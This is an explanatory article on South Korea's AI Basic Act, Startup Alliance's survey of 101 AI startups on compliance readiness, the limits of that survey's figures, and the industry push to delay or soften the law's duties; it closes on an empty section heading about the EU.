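# Startup Alliance's survey on readiness for South Korea's AI Basic Act and the push to delay the law

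## The AI Basic Act and Startup Alliance

The AI Basic Act is South Korea's framework law on artificial intelligence. The National Assembly passed it in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. It combines state support for the AI industry with duties for companies that offer AI products and services. On 3 December 2025, Startup Alliance, a non-profit that supports South Korean startups, reported that only 2% of the 101 AI startups it surveyed had a plan for complying. Korean and foreign news outlets cited the figure as evidence that the law was coming too soon.

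### How the law came about

The government put an AI law on its agenda in December 2019. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. Sangchul Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, sits on a division of the presidential AI council and has long argued for amending the Act. Lawmakers introduced eleven bills in the 2020–2024 National Assembly, and a subcommittee merged them in February 2023. The merged bill included the principle that AI products should be allowed first and regulated later. Civil-society groups and the National Human Rights Commission objected, and the bill lapsed when the Assembly's term ended.

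Members of the next Assembly introduced nineteen bills. Five came from the ruling party, twelve from the opposition and two from both sides together, according to *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024), a briefing by the Seoul law firm Shin & Kim. The science committee merged them on 26 November 2024. During the process, lawmakers dropped the "allow first" principle and renamed "high-risk AI" as "high-impact AI". When the bill reached the judiciary committee in December, its chair argued for passing it and fixing any gaps by amendment. The full Assembly passed it on 26 December. Support was overwhelming in both camps, according to Choi's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*, even though President Yoon Suk Yeol's declaration of martial law and his impeachment had caused political turmoil that month.

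According to *인공지능 시대의 새로운 서막* (2024), the Ministry of Science and ICT's announcement of the vote, companies would have a year to prepare. They spent most of that year without knowing the specific rules, because the Act leaves thresholds and procedures to an enforcement decree, a government regulation that sets out the details of a statute. The ministry released a draft decree on 17 September 2025, the final text on 21 January 2026, and its guidelines the next day, when the law took effect.

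### Whom the Act binds

The Act places duties on two kinds of "AI business operators". Developers build AI and provide it to others, while AI-using operators build products or services on AI that someone else developed. Shin & Kim's *The AI Basic Act and the Content Industry* (2026) cites Naver, with its HyperCLOVA model, as a developer, and Wrtn Technologies, which offers a writing service built on AI models, as an AI-using operator. A YouTuber who makes videos with OpenAI's Sora counts as a user and has no duties under the Act. The Act also doesn't bind a company merely because its staff use AI for internal work. Foreign companies fall under the Act if their services affect the Korean market or Korean users, and the largest must appoint a local agent.

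The ministry's guidelines define "user" broadly. Park gives the example of a hiring tool that one company develops, a startup resells, and an employer uses to screen job applicants. The EU's AI Act gives the employer duties towards the applicants. Under the Korean guidelines the employer is a user, so the developer and the reseller owe duties to the employer, and the applicants get little direct protection. Park thinks this reading fits the statute's wording poorly, and the guidelines do not bind the courts. The reading also imposes duties on resellers, many of them small startups, for the benefit of customers who often have more bargaining power.

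### Articles 31 to 35

Article 31 contains the duties most companies will face. A company whose product runs on generative or high-impact AI must tell users so in advance. If the AI is generative, the company must also label its output as made by AI. When people could mistake AI-generated sound, images or video for the real thing, the company must add a notice or label that users can clearly recognise.

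A line in the terms of use or on the screen is enough to give advance notice. Under the ministry's guidelines, a logo or notice in the interface is also enough to label output that stays inside a service, but once a user can download or share the output, the file itself must carry a mark. The mark can be visible or audible. It can also be machine-readable, such as metadata, if the company also tells the user at least once. A deepfake video needs a mark that people can perceive throughout playback, with some flexibility for works of art. Park considers the overlap between the two labelling paragraphs a drafting error and points out that the Act does not cover the private individuals who make most deepfakes.

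Article 32 sets safety rules for AI systems trained with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps, if they also use state-of-the-art technology and pose a risk of broad and significant effects on life, safety or basic rights. Developers must assess and reduce risks over the system's whole life, monitor for accidents and respond to them, and report to the ministry. No Korean model had reached the compute threshold when Park wrote in spring 2026. Park cites outside estimates of 3.8 × 10²⁶ operations for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4.

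Under Article 33 a company must check before launch whether its system counts as high-impact AI, and it may ask the ministry for a ruling. The definition has two parts. The system must have the potential to affect human life, safety or fundamental rights significantly, and it must operate in an area on the Act's list. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), an English translation, gives these areas:

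- energy supply, drinking water and nuclear facilities
- health care and medical devices
- biometric analysis for criminal investigations and arrests
- judgments with a significant effect on a person's rights and duties, such as hiring and lending
- transport
- government decisions that affect the public, such as eligibility for services
- the assessment of pupils from early childhood to secondary school

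The government can add further areas by decree.

It is uncertain how many products this covers. The ministry's guidelines limit the hiring category to fully automated hiring, and the ministry said in January 2026 that little besides highly automated self-driving cars then qualified. Lawyers advising companies have been more cautious. Lee Kwang-wook (2026), in *[AI & LAW] 우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야*, recommends a closer review wherever AI makes or heavily influences a decision about a person in lending, insurance, hiring or medicine. Startups in those fields have some reason to doubt that the ministry's narrow reading will hold.

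A company that does offer high-impact AI comes under Article 34, the most demanding part of the Act. It must:

- run a risk-management plan
- explain the system's results, the main criteria behind them and the training data in outline, as far as is technically feasible
- operate a plan for protecting users
- put people in charge of overseeing the system
- keep documents that prove all this

The guidelines break these duties into 23 items, most of which apply to both developers and AI-using operators. The decree exempts some products, including digital medical products and self-driving cars, from all or part of the duties if they comply with the laws of their own sector.

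Under Article 35, which is less strict, a company offering a product built on high-impact AI must "endeavor" to assess its effect on people's fundamental rights beforehand. There is no penalty for not doing so, but companies have a commercial incentive because public bodies must give priority to assessed products.

### Investigations and fines

Article 40 lets the ministry open a fact-finding investigation when it discovers or suspects a breach, or when someone reports one. This covers output labelling, the safety duties for very large systems and the duties for high-impact AI. If the ministry finds a breach, it can order the company to stop or correct it.

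The maximum fine is 30 million won, which the law firm Cooley converts to about US$21,000. Shin & Kim's 2024 briefing lists only three grounds for it: failing to give users advance notice, failing to appoint a local agent, and disobeying a stop or correction order. A company that doesn't label its output, or has no risk-management plan for a high-impact system, is therefore fined only if it also ignores an order. The ministry is also holding back fines for at least a year and reserving investigations for exceptional cases, according to Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content*.

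For a small company, the fine may matter less than the rest of the process. An order to stop could take its only product off the market, and responding to an investigation takes staff time it may not have.

### A small company with a chatbot

A ten-person company that runs an online shop might pay for access to another firm's large language model and use it to answer customers' questions about deliveries and returns in a chat window. Lee Kwang-wook gives a nearly identical example of a typical AI-using operator, so the Act applies to this company even though it has developed no AI of its own.

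Both basic duties in Article 31 apply. The shop must tell customers in advance that the chat runs on generative AI, and it must mark the answers as AI-made. Under the guidelines, an opening notice or a permanent logo in the chat window is enough to mark the answers. One well-placed sentence could probably meet both duties. If customers can download the conversation as a file, the file needs its own label in the header or metadata. The deepfake rule does not apply because the chatbot produces only text.

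The safety duties in Article 32 do not apply to the shop. If the purchased model exceeds the compute threshold, those duties fall on its developer. As written, Article 33 requires every business operator to check for high-impact AI, although Park says the guidelines leave that step to developers. A careful shop would still check, which would be quick because retail customer service is not on the list of high-impact uses, and Articles 34 and 35 would therefore not apply.

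Small changes in how a company uses a model can change its duties under the Act. If the staff use the same model only to summarise their own documents, the Act does not apply to the company. If the company adapts the chatbot for a lender and the model is used to decide who gets a loan, the duties for high-impact AI may apply in full. Complying is easy for an ordinary chatbot once the company knows which duties apply. Working that out is harder, and a startup in lending, hiring or health could not be sure of the answer while the decree and guidelines were still in draft.

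### Startup Alliance

Naver, the company behind South Korea's largest search engine, and the forerunner of today's science ministry created Startup Alliance in 2013, according to the European Cluster Collaboration Platform's *Bringing Start-up Alliance in the spotlight*. Startup Alliance's own slides, *Korea Startup Ecosystem* (2023), give the year as 2014. The government initiated the project and Naver committed to funding its first five years, according to Kim's *Building up the startup ecosystem in Korea* (2015). The science ministry now enforces the AI Basic Act.

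Naver remained the main sponsor for about a decade. Venture Square's *Startup Alliance Announces New Members at 'Startup Ecosystem Conference 2025'* (2025) lists the 22 new members that Startup Alliance announced in May 2025. Most are investors, such as Altos Ventures, SBVA and IMM Investment. The others include Amazon Web Services, two law firms, and Kakao, which runs the country's dominant messaging app.

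Lim Jung-wook joined Lee Ki-dae as co-head of Startup Alliance on 2 January 2026. Lim, who had earlier run the American internet company Lycos, was the organisation's first head and led it for seven years from 2013. He later worked in venture capital and then at the Ministry of SMEs and Startups, as the official responsible for startups and venture innovation. Startup Alliance announced the appointment on 29 December 2025, less than a month before the AI Basic Act took effect, and said it wanted to strengthen its role as a policy think tank, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Startup Alliance Appoints Jungwook Lim*.

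Much of Startup Alliance's work has little to do with legislation. It introduces founders to investors, runs networking events and boot camps, helps startups expand abroad and holds an annual conference. It has also long tried to make public authorities more responsive to startups, partly by publishing research. Its December 2025 report is Park's only source for what Korean startups think of the AI Basic Act.

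The organisation and its members have a stake in how strict the Act is, and the members would gain from lighter duties. Investors do better when young companies spend money on growth instead of compliance. Naver is an AI developer under the Act. Amazon Web Services sells computing services to AI companies, and the Business Software Alliance, a trade group that represents it, asked the ministry in October 2025 to change the draft rules. These interests do not make the survey's figures wrong.

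Startup Alliance had used a survey in a regulatory dispute before. In December 2023 the government announced a platform competition law, under which the Korea Fair Trade Commission would designate dominant online platforms in advance and restrict certain unfair practices. The commission said the law would protect smaller platforms and startups. In late January 2024 Startup Alliance asked 106 startup founders and chief executives how the law would affect startups. Platum's *Majority of Platform Startups are Negative about the Platform Fair Competition Promotion* reports that 52.8% expected it to harm the startup ecosystem, 14.1% expected it to help, and the rest predicted neither. Among platform startups, 54.4% expected harm.

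The respondents also said what they feared:

| Expected effect of the platform law | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Rules based on transaction volume or user numbers would slow the growth of unprofitable startups | 50.9% |
| Global platforms such as Google and Netflix would gain ground in Korea | 45.3% |
| Unclear criteria would leave startups unsure whether the law covered them | 39.6% |
| Startups would find it harder to sell to, or raise money from, platform companies | 32.1% |

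The survey lasted between five days and a week. Platum reports that it closed on 26 January, while KoreaTechDesk's *Survey Reveals 52% of Korean Startups Anticipate Negative Impact from Proposed Platform* gives 29 January. On 31 January, Startup Alliance co-hosted a seminar on the bill. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Platform Act to Restrict Startup Growth... Reasons for Investment Also Disappear*, Choi Seong-jin, who led a separate industry body called Korea Startup Forum, said there that startups, investors and "the entire ecosystem" opposed regulating large platforms. The survey only partly supported that claim, since 56 of the 106 respondents (52.8%) expected a negative impact. The bill was also directly relevant to Naver, which was then Startup Alliance's main sponsor and an obvious candidate for designation as a dominant platform.

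## What the survey asked and what it can show

Startup Alliance published the survey in a report called *AI Basic Act and Startups: The Reality Faced by AI Startups*. The most detailed press account, The Asia Business Daily's *98% of AI Startups "Unprepared for AI Basic Act"* (2025), gives the companies' answers to two questions, one on how well they had prepared for the Act and one on which provisions they found most restrictive. It also summarises the burdens they described.

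### How ready the startups were

The newspaper gives percentages, and the numbers of firms follow from them.

| Answer | Share | Firms |
|---|---|---|
| Has a response plan and is preparing | 2% | 2 |
| Does not know the details and is not prepared | 48.5% | 49 |
| Knows of the law but has insufficient measures in place | 48.5% | 49 |
| Answer not given in the article | about 1% | 1 |

The three published answers account for 100 of the 101 firms. The remaining firm may have skipped the question or chosen a fourth option that the article left out. Only two firms said they had a plan, so the prepared group would grow by half if the remaining firm had said it was fully ready.

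Each of the three answers combines knowledge of the law with preparation for it. None fits a company that had read the Act and concluded it did not need to do anything, or one that already labelled its AI output without knowing the law would require it.

The third answer also covers a wide range of companies. A startup could reasonably have called its measures insufficient whether it had added an AI notice to its app and was waiting for the final rules or had only read a news story about the Act. The 49 firms that chose this answer knew about the law, and some may have done much of the work needed to comply.

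### The provisions they found most restrictive

The answers to the second question are harder to interpret, because most of the options match the Act poorly.

| Provision named in the survey | Share | Firms | What the Act requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability and safety certification | 27.7% | 28 | Certification is voluntary |
| Dataset transparency | 23.8% | 24 | An outline of the training data, for high-impact AI only |
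| Designation, registration and verification of high-risk AI | 17.8% | 18 | A check by the company itself, with no register |
| Labelling of generative AI output | 15.8% | 16 | Labelling, much as the option describes it |

Under Article 30 of the Act, the ministry may support companies that voluntarily seek certification. Companies offering high-impact AI should try to obtain certification beforehand, but the article sets no penalty if they don't. Public bodies must give certified products priority when they buy high-impact AI, so a startup that sells to the government might treat certification as compulsory in practice. Most of the 28 firms that chose this option had no legal duty to obtain certification.

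The AI Basic Act does not require companies to publish their datasets. The term "high-risk AI" was also out of date, since lawmakers had replaced it a year before the survey came out.

The first three options resemble the EU's AI Act more closely than the Korean Act. The EU law has a "high-risk" category, requires conformity assessments before launch and sets up a public register. Whoever drafted the question may have had European law in mind, or the newspaper may have shortened or loosely translated the options. Either way, 70 of the 101 startups picked a provision that the Korean Act either lacks or contains only in a weaker form.

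All four percentages correspond to whole numbers of firms out of 101, so the question evidently went to the full sample, including the 49 firms that did not know the details of the law. If each firm chose one provision, 86 firms chose one of these four. Only 52 firms had given any other answer about readiness, so at least 34 of the 86 had said they did not know the law's details.

The order of the four is also uncertain, since four firms separate first place from second. Even the twelve-firm gap between certification and labelling could plausibly be due to chance in a sample this small.

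The reasons the companies gave are more informative. They most often said the standards were unclear about how far the duty to notify users extended, what counted as generative AI, and how to tell whether a system was high-impact. They also expected certification procedures and explanations of their data to be a burden. Startup Alliance concluded that most companies found the uncertainty harder to deal with than the rules themselves. The Asia Business Daily gives no figures for these reasons, so readers cannot check how many companies "most" represents.

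Later evidence supports the complaint about unclear standards. *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (Cho Byeo-ri, 2026), published in the technology newspaper Electronic Times, reports that the ministry's support desk for companies with questions about the Act had received 461 online enquiries by September 2026. Of these, 212 (46%) concerned the transparency duties in Article 31. Cho also found continuing confusion about what counts as high-impact AI, eight months after the Act took effect.

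The enquiries fit the survey's ranking less well. Labelling, part of Article 31, came last of the four provisions in the survey, but once companies had to apply the law, nearly half of their questions were about that article. The comparison is rough because the desk serves companies of every kind, and a duty can raise many questions without being the most burdensome. Still, it suggests that the startups' early fears about certification and registration did not predict the later difficulties well.

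### When and how the startups answered

The Asia Business Daily's account of the December report does not give the survey's dates or method. An earlier Startup Alliance report may supply both, as it also covers 101 AI startups. *스타트업이 기대하는 AI 정책 방향* (2025), or "AI Policy Directions Expected by Startups", appeared in October. Its respondents completed an online questionnaire between 10 and 19 September 2025 through Remember, a business networking platform.

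The questions in the October report are about the government's plans for supporting AI. Asked which policy they had the highest hopes for, 23 startups chose infrastructure such as computing power, 21 chose regulatory reform and 19 chose investment and finance. The report contains no question about readiness for the AI Basic Act, but it warns that companies would face a gap if the government was slow to produce the detailed rules under the Act.

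Startup Alliance may have asked about the Act in the same questionnaire and held the answers until December. Two separate surveys of exactly 101 AI startups within three months would be quite a coincidence. But the organisation often surveys about a hundred companies, as when it asked 106 founders about the platform law. The use of Remember in September doesn't prove much either, because Startup Alliance had used the platform for its annual survey the previous September, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Frozen Startups... 6 out of 10 Say "Investment Market Shrinking"* (2024).

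The Asia Business Daily's *Does This Qualify as High-Impact AI?* (2026), published in January, instead dates the survey to December 2025. Since the report came out on 3 December, Startup Alliance would have had at most three days to collect the answers, analyse them and write the report. The journalist probably confused the survey date with the publication date. September is the most likely date, but the published evidence is not conclusive.

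If the startups did answer in September, they did so in the same two weeks that the ministry first released its draft decree, and few could have studied it by then.

Whatever the survey's exact date, the startups answered it before the final decree and guidelines existed. They could plan for the statute and perhaps for a draft, but not for the thresholds and exemptions that would determine their obligations. The same January article describes an employee at a Series B startup who had 420 pages of detailed rules and guidelines to work through. He considered his company fairly lucky because it had someone to read them.

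### What two firms out of 101 can show

Even if Startup Alliance had drawn its 101 firms at random from all Korean AI startups, the true share with a plan could differ from 2% by chance. Statisticians usually express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of every 100 random samples.

The simplest formula breaks down for such a small share and gives a lower limit below zero. The Wilson formula avoids this problem. With *p* as the observed share (2/101), *n* as the number of firms (101) and *z* as 1.96, the limits are:

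(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The true share of startups with a plan could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 7%. Even at 7%, more than three times the reported share, 93 of every 100 startups would have had no plan. The range for startups that did not know the details is wider, from 39% to 58% around the reported 48.5%, so they may or may not have been a majority.

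These ranges account only for chance variation in a random sample. If the answers came from the September survey, the respondents were users of one networking platform who chose to fill in a questionnaire. They may differ from other founders and employees in ways that no formula can correct.

The companies in the September survey were also fairly well funded. Of the 101, 46 were at Series B or later, which the October report defines as 5 billion won or more (roughly US$3.5 million). Another 38 were in the two stages below that, and 17 were at the seed stage. Better-funded companies are more likely to employ someone who deals with regulation, so a sample with more young companies might have contained fewer plans. The survey could also have undercounted plans, because someone answering on a phone for a company of 80 people may not know what its lawyer has been working on.

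Neither problem seems large enough to overturn the basic finding that few Korean AI startups had a plan for the Act in the autumn of 2025. The survey is much weaker evidence for the exact figure, and it cannot show how many startups needed a plan.

### Whether the startups had duties to plan for

No respondent was breaking the Act, because it had not yet taken effect. Even once it did, a company without a plan would not necessarily be in breach. A one-line notice may be enough for an online shop with a chatbot, and the owner would be unlikely to call that a response plan. A startup with a long compliance document could still break the law by wrongly deciding that its product was not high-impact AI.

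The September survey counted any startup that developed or provided a product or service using AI. The Act's main duties apply to fewer companies, those that offer generative AI, high-impact AI or very high-performance AI, as Shin & Kim explained in February 2026. A startup whose software spots scratches on car parts or forecasts a retailer's sales counts as an AI startup in the survey, but it probably has little to do under the Act beyond checking that its product is not high-impact.

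No Korean model was large enough to trigger the duties for very high-performance AI, and hardly any products counted as high-impact under the ministry's narrow reading of the term. If that reading holds, almost every respondent with substantial duties had them because it offered generative AI. The published results do not show how many respondents offered it.

Some could not have answered that question themselves. Jeong Ju-yeon, a researcher at Startup Alliance, discusses borderline cases in *AI기본법 '표시의무', 현장은 무엇을 고민하는가* (2026), a paper on the labelling duty. Tools that transcribe speech, read text aloud or translate documents often run on large language models, but Jeong doubts that they should count as generative AI, because they convert existing information into another form instead of creating something new.

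The decree adds exemptions, for example when a service's name or screen makes its use of AI obvious. According to Jeong, companies have found few concrete examples of these exemptions, so they tend to label more than they may need to, to be safe. The maker of a transcription app could therefore have been unsure whether it needed a plan.

This uncertainty makes the startups' complaint about unclear standards more credible, but it also makes the 2% harder to interpret. The firms without a plan probably included some that had serious duties and had not prepared, and others that had almost nothing to prepare. Asking what each company's product did would have helped to separate the two groups.

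### Dutch businesses and the EU's AI Act

Low readiness for AI laws is also found outside South Korea. The Netherlands Chamber of Commerce (KVK) asked Dutch entrepreneurs about the EU's AI Act. Half did not know the law, 7% were well informed and only 2–3% were actively preparing, according to KVK's *SMEs are aware of the possible impact, but do not act*. Among businesses with ten or more employees, 44% expected the law to affect them, compared with 22% of smaller ones, but hardly any of these larger businesses were taking measures.

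The Dutch and Korean figures are very close, but 2% is more worrying in the Korean case because the samples differ. KVK surveyed entrepreneurs in general, many of whom will have few or no duties under European law, while Startup Alliance surveyed companies that sell AI and had far more reason to pay attention.

The Dutch result weakens the inference from "2% had a plan" to "the law is coming too soon". The EU's AI Act entered into force in 2024 and its duties apply in stages; most were originally due in 2026. Dutch businesses had a long warning and still did very little. Small companies may leave compliance until a deadline or a customer forces them to act. If Korean startups behave the same way, a later start date might not have led many more of them to make plans.

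A delay could have given the ministry time to finish the rules before companies had to follow them. The startups' complaints about unclear standards support that argument for a delay better than the 2% figure does.

### How 2% became 98%

The Asia Business Daily instead reported in its headline of 3 December that 98% of AI startups were "unprepared". In the survey, 98 firms, or 97% of the sample, described themselves as unprepared or insufficiently prepared. The figure reaches 98% only if the firm with the missing answer is also counted as unprepared. The change of wording matters more than this small error, because the headline grouped companies that knew the law and may have started work with companies that knew nothing about its details.

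The result was soon used to argue against strict regulation. On 14 December, Financial News published *World's First Implementation of AI Law* (2025), an editorial urging caution so that the law would not stifle the industry, and illustrated it with Startup Alliance's chart of awareness and preparedness.

On 6 January 2026, Startup Alliance held a roundtable at the National Assembly with Hwang Jeonga, a lawmaker from the governing Democratic Party. The Asia Business Daily's *Ahead of the World's First AI Framework Act* (2026) covered the event under the subheading "Only 2% of Companies Prepared for Compliance". The text mentions 101 AI companies, but someone who read only the subheading could think the figure applied to Korean companies in general.

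When the Act took effect on 22 January, KoreaTechDesk reported that just 2% of the country's AI startups had "formal compliance frameworks" in place ahead of that date. It had generalised from a sample of 101 to the whole sector and described a plan as a formal framework. It also implied that the figure described companies on the eve of enforcement, but the answers were at least seven weeks old by then, and probably four months old.

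Startups' behaviour may have changed after the survey. The Asia Business Daily's January article on high-impact AI repeated the 2% figure, but also described startups without legal staff scrambling to find law firms. Those startups were no longer ignoring the Act, though they may still have lacked a plan.

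## What Startup Alliance and its allies asked for

Some critics of the AI Basic Act wanted the National Assembly to postpone the law's duties, some wanted the ministry to suspend fines and investigations, and some wanted the ministry to rewrite the standards. The first two requests are easy to confuse because the Korean word *yuye* can mean either postponing a rule or suspending the penalty for breaking it. Startup Alliance mostly asked for better standards, while several people it invited to its events argued for postponement.

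### The first calls for delay

The campaign began within a week of the Assembly's vote. On 31 December 2024, the research institute of the Korea Internet Corporations Association, a trade body for internet companies, published the paper "Promotion Laws That Block Industry", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Concerns Over AI Basic Act's Ambiguous Regulations Hindering Industry Development*.

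The association's chairman, Park Seong-ho, raised the complaint with the Assembly's science committee on 25 February 2025. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time*, he wanted the Act's industry-support provisions to start on time and its regulatory provisions to follow in stages after two to three years. He called this a grace period, but it was closer to a postponement because the duties would have started later.

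Park Seong-ho said that enforcing the rules before any other country did could burden the whole industry. He found "high-impact AI" hard to define and thought companies would struggle to use the labelling exemptions. He also worried about investigations, which a competitor could set off with a false complaint. The ministry had promised to use its power to investigate as little as possible.

Hwang Jeonga, the Democratic Party lawmaker who later co-hosted Startup Alliance's roundtable, turned the idea into a bill in April 2025. She and her colleagues proposed delaying Articles 31 to 35 by three years, to January 2029, so that the country could concentrate on promoting the industry, according to MLex's *Lawmakers propose delaying regulation measures in South Korea AI law* (2025). The bill would have protected startups far more than suspending fines would, because the ministry's power to investigate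 mainly concerns breaches of those articles, and officials would have had little to investigate until 2029.

The bill soon stalled. Yoo's *AI law revision may not proceed quickly* (2025) reported that in June Hwang said the Assembly was unlikely to review it soon, because the new government of Lee Jae-myung, from her own party, had not settled its AI policy. The Assembly amended the Act in December 2025. The changes included a reorganised presidential AI committee and more support for innovation and public-sector adoption, according to Yoo's *South Korea AI Basic Act amendment approved* (2025). They did not include Hwang's delay, and Articles 31 to 35 took effect with the rest of the Act. It is unclear whether the science committee formally dropped her bill or left it pending.

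### The forum with Hwang

In mid-2025, before the ministry released its draft decree, Startup Alliance held a forum at the National Assembly with Hwang and the Korea Venture Startup Association. Venture Square's *Startup Alliance Holds Discussion* gives the fullest account.

Sangchul Park, the Seoul National University law professor, argued for Hwang's three-year delay. He said that the Act followed the EU in applying one set of rules to every sector, and that the rules should instead depend on how people use AI. He objected to uniform labelling, the vague definition of high-impact AI and a compute threshold set without regard to how the technology was developing. Park wanted the government to use the three years to redesign these provisions.

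He also argued that other countries were slowing down. Canada had abandoned its AI and Data Act, Europeans kept discussing delaying their own AI law, and American lawmakers had tried to impose a ten-year ban on state and local AI rules. Only the European example closely resembled his proposal. Canada's bill had lapsed before becoming law, and the US Senate rejected the ban in July 2025.

Jeon Seong-min, a business professor at Gachon University, called a three-year delay a stopgap. He thought Korea was weak in both AI models and infrastructure and needed legal reform along with a strategy built around platforms (cloud services, operating systems and app stores). He also thought the Act supported small companies but neglected their ties to platform companies. His proposal would also suit large platform companies such as Naver.

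Two other speakers wanted more than a delay. Kim Joo-hee of Dongduk Women's University feared that certification without specific standards would mean long checks and high costs for startups, and called for realistic rules and public investment. Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher for the National Assembly, wanted all AI regulation to be systematically reorganised. BHSN founder Lim Jeong-geun preferred self-regulation, with a central body to settle disputes between ministries over what the rules meant.

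Lee Ki-dae, then the sole head of Startup Alliance, warned that capable founders were already considering the United States and that the Act could push them out. He asked for "a more cautious approach" to introducing regulation. His request is compatible with postponement, but in his reported remarks he did not name a new date or endorse the bill.

Kim Kyung-man, the ministry's director-general for AI policy, answered that more than 90% of its work was supporting AI. He agreed that Korea needed a flexible approach and said his officials were writing the decree, two public notices and five guidelines. He promised companies another chance to comment but did not offer to postpone anything.

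### Four recommendations for the decree

Startup Alliance published its December 2025 report while the ministry was consulting the public on the draft decree. Lee Ki-dae said he hoped the government would listen to industry during the consultation. The Asia Business Daily lists four matters that Startup Alliance wanted the government to reconsider before finalising the text:

- concrete criteria and realistic procedures for high-impact AI
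- labelling duties that vary with the type of media and the level of risk
- a computing-power threshold based on the AI model
- recognition that deferring investigations and keeping fines small would not remove the regulatory risk

The first recommendation concerned the process as well as the definition. AI services change constantly, and one founder said asking the ministry for a ruling after each update would be an unbearable burden, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *New sweeping AI law leaves tech industry unsure, unprepared* (2025). Jeong Ju-yeon, the Startup Alliance researcher, told the newspaper that many health care and education startups could easily fall into the category. She expected companies to start avoiding legally risky fields when planning products.

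The complaint about labelling was that the same duty could cover both a deceptive video and an ordinary creative work. An official at an AI content company said that hundreds of people may work on something made with AI, yet consumers may turn away once they see the label, according to The Korea Times' *AI law set to be implemented next month amid biz concerns* (2025). The final rules partly matched what Startup Alliance wanted, since they are stricter for deepfakes than for other output. Companies still had to work out when minor editing counts as generation, and in July 2026 a lawmaker proposed exempting minor editing from the labelling duty, as The Asia Business Daily reported in *Simple Editing Exempt from AI Labeling Obligation*.

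The third recommendation was probably about how to count computing power when one product uses several models. If the ministry added up the computing power used to train every model in a system, the system could cross the threshold even if no single model did. This mattered less to startups than the other three points because no Korean model had reached the threshold.

The fourth responded to the government's plan to suspend fines for at least a year. An official at a Korean internet company told Korea JoongAng Daily that even the possibility of a complaint or investigation could hold back business decisions, and that an investigation could damage trust in a brand. Lee Seong-yeob, a Korea University professor, proposed going further and suspending investigations as well as enforcement, unless a company had caused serious risk deliberately or through gross negligence. Like the government's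 plan, his proposal would have left the law's duties in force.

### Whether Startup Alliance asked for postponement

Startup Alliance does not appear to have formally asked the Assembly to postpone the Act. In April 2025, the month of Hwang's bill, it published a report on what the decree should address, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Startup Alliance Publishes Report on Key Issues of AI Basic Act*. The report covered five problems: the definition of high-impact AI, the breadth of the labelling duty, overlap with existing laws, unclear grounds for investigations, and the risk that a few institutions would monopolise testing and certification. Lee Ki-dae asked for a decree that was "innovation-friendly and feasible".

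In its October report, Startup Alliance asked the government to finish the detailed rules quickly and bring Korean regulation into line with global standards. It would have had less reason to hurry the rules if it had been set on a three-year delay. The December recommendations also addressed the content of the decree.

The organisation nevertheless helped the campaign for postponement. It shared a platform with the bill's sponsor, gave Park an audience for his argument, and produced the figure that others used to show companies weren't ready. It may have privately supported a delay, or it may have thought influencing the decree was more realistic once Hwang's bill had stalled.

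By the time of the roundtable on 6 January 2026, about two weeks before the Act was due to take effect, participants were asking for changes in how it would work. Lim Jung-wook, the new co-head of Startup Alliance, said effectiveness, predictability and international alignment mattered as well as speed. Choi Jiyeong of the Korea Startup Forum asked for clear interpretations and support that would reduce the cost of complying, according to The Asia Business Daily.

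The founders had more specific complaints. Lee Hoyoung, who runs the content company Toonsquare, said the distinction between users and service providers or developers was unclear. Jung Jieun of KODIT asked how anyone could determine AI's share in a work that people had also edited. She thought it excessive to hold AI companies responsible when users altered or removed watermarks. Hwang, who no longer spoke of delay, promised to keep listening after the Act took effect and to make improvements as needed.

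On 22 January, the day the duties began, Lim said many founders were frustrated that key details remained unsettled. Describing their resentment, he asked, "Why do we have to be the first to do this?" (quoted in Firstpost's *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI*, 2026). By then, a postponement would have required a new law.

In September 2026 Startup Alliance published a booklet of twelve requests for the National Assembly's annual audit of the government. The first was for coherent regulation and a stronger AI industry, according to Money Today's *From AI to entrepreneurial second chances*. Others concerned training data, working hours, investment and support for founders whose companies had failed. Startup Alliance also wanted lawmakers to re-examine the basis for regulating platforms, the subject of its 2024 survey.

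The booklet covered several laws, including the AI Basic Act. Lee Ki-dae, by then co-head, asked for rules proportionate to a company's size and the actual risk. This request was broader than the December recommendations, which had distinguished between levels of risk but not between large and small companies.

### Legal staff and unclear standards

Startups had good evidence that they lacked the staff to deal with the Act. One employee, who had 420 pages of rules to read, could do almost no other work. The ministry responded with a support centre with legal and technical experts who had helped draft the detailed rules, according to KoreaTechDesk. But some startups were reluctant to use it because they would have to give the government internal and technical information, The Asia Business Daily reported.

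A later start date would not have solved this problem, because a ten-person company without a lawyer in 2026 may well still not have one in 2029. Shorter guidance, simpler duties for small companies or confidential advice would help more, and Choi Jiyeong's request at the roundtable was closer to these measures.

Some of the Act's other critics disliked special treatment for small firms. Kim Se-jin and Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argued in *통합적 접근의 명암* (2025) that rules putting small and medium-sized companies first could prevent Korean firms from reaching the scale they needed to compete. They also thought the labelling rules, compute thresholds and high-impact designation created paperwork without making companies much more accountable. They wanted the Assembly to start by making structural amendments to the Act.

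The complaint about unclear standards was a better reason for a delay. The consultation on the decree closed on 22 December 2025, and government reviews were still to come, so Financial News expected the final text only just before the Act took effect. One internet company official compared the situation to building a skyscraper without a blueprint. The Business Software Alliance repeated its October request for more detail on the last day of the consultation.

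The ministry promised guidance before penalties and interpreted "high-impact AI" narrowly, which reduced the immediate risk to companies but did not give them time to redesign their products around the final rules. A postponement of six months or a year from the decree's publication would have given them that time. Unclear standards alone do not explain why the industry needed three years.

Any delay would have left some uncertainty, because officials and companies learn where a definition is unclear by applying it. Jeong Ju-yeon said in January 2026 that improvements should draw on cases that arose after the Act took effect. The Act still faced implementation problems in July 2026, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026).

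### Whether Korea should have waited for the EU

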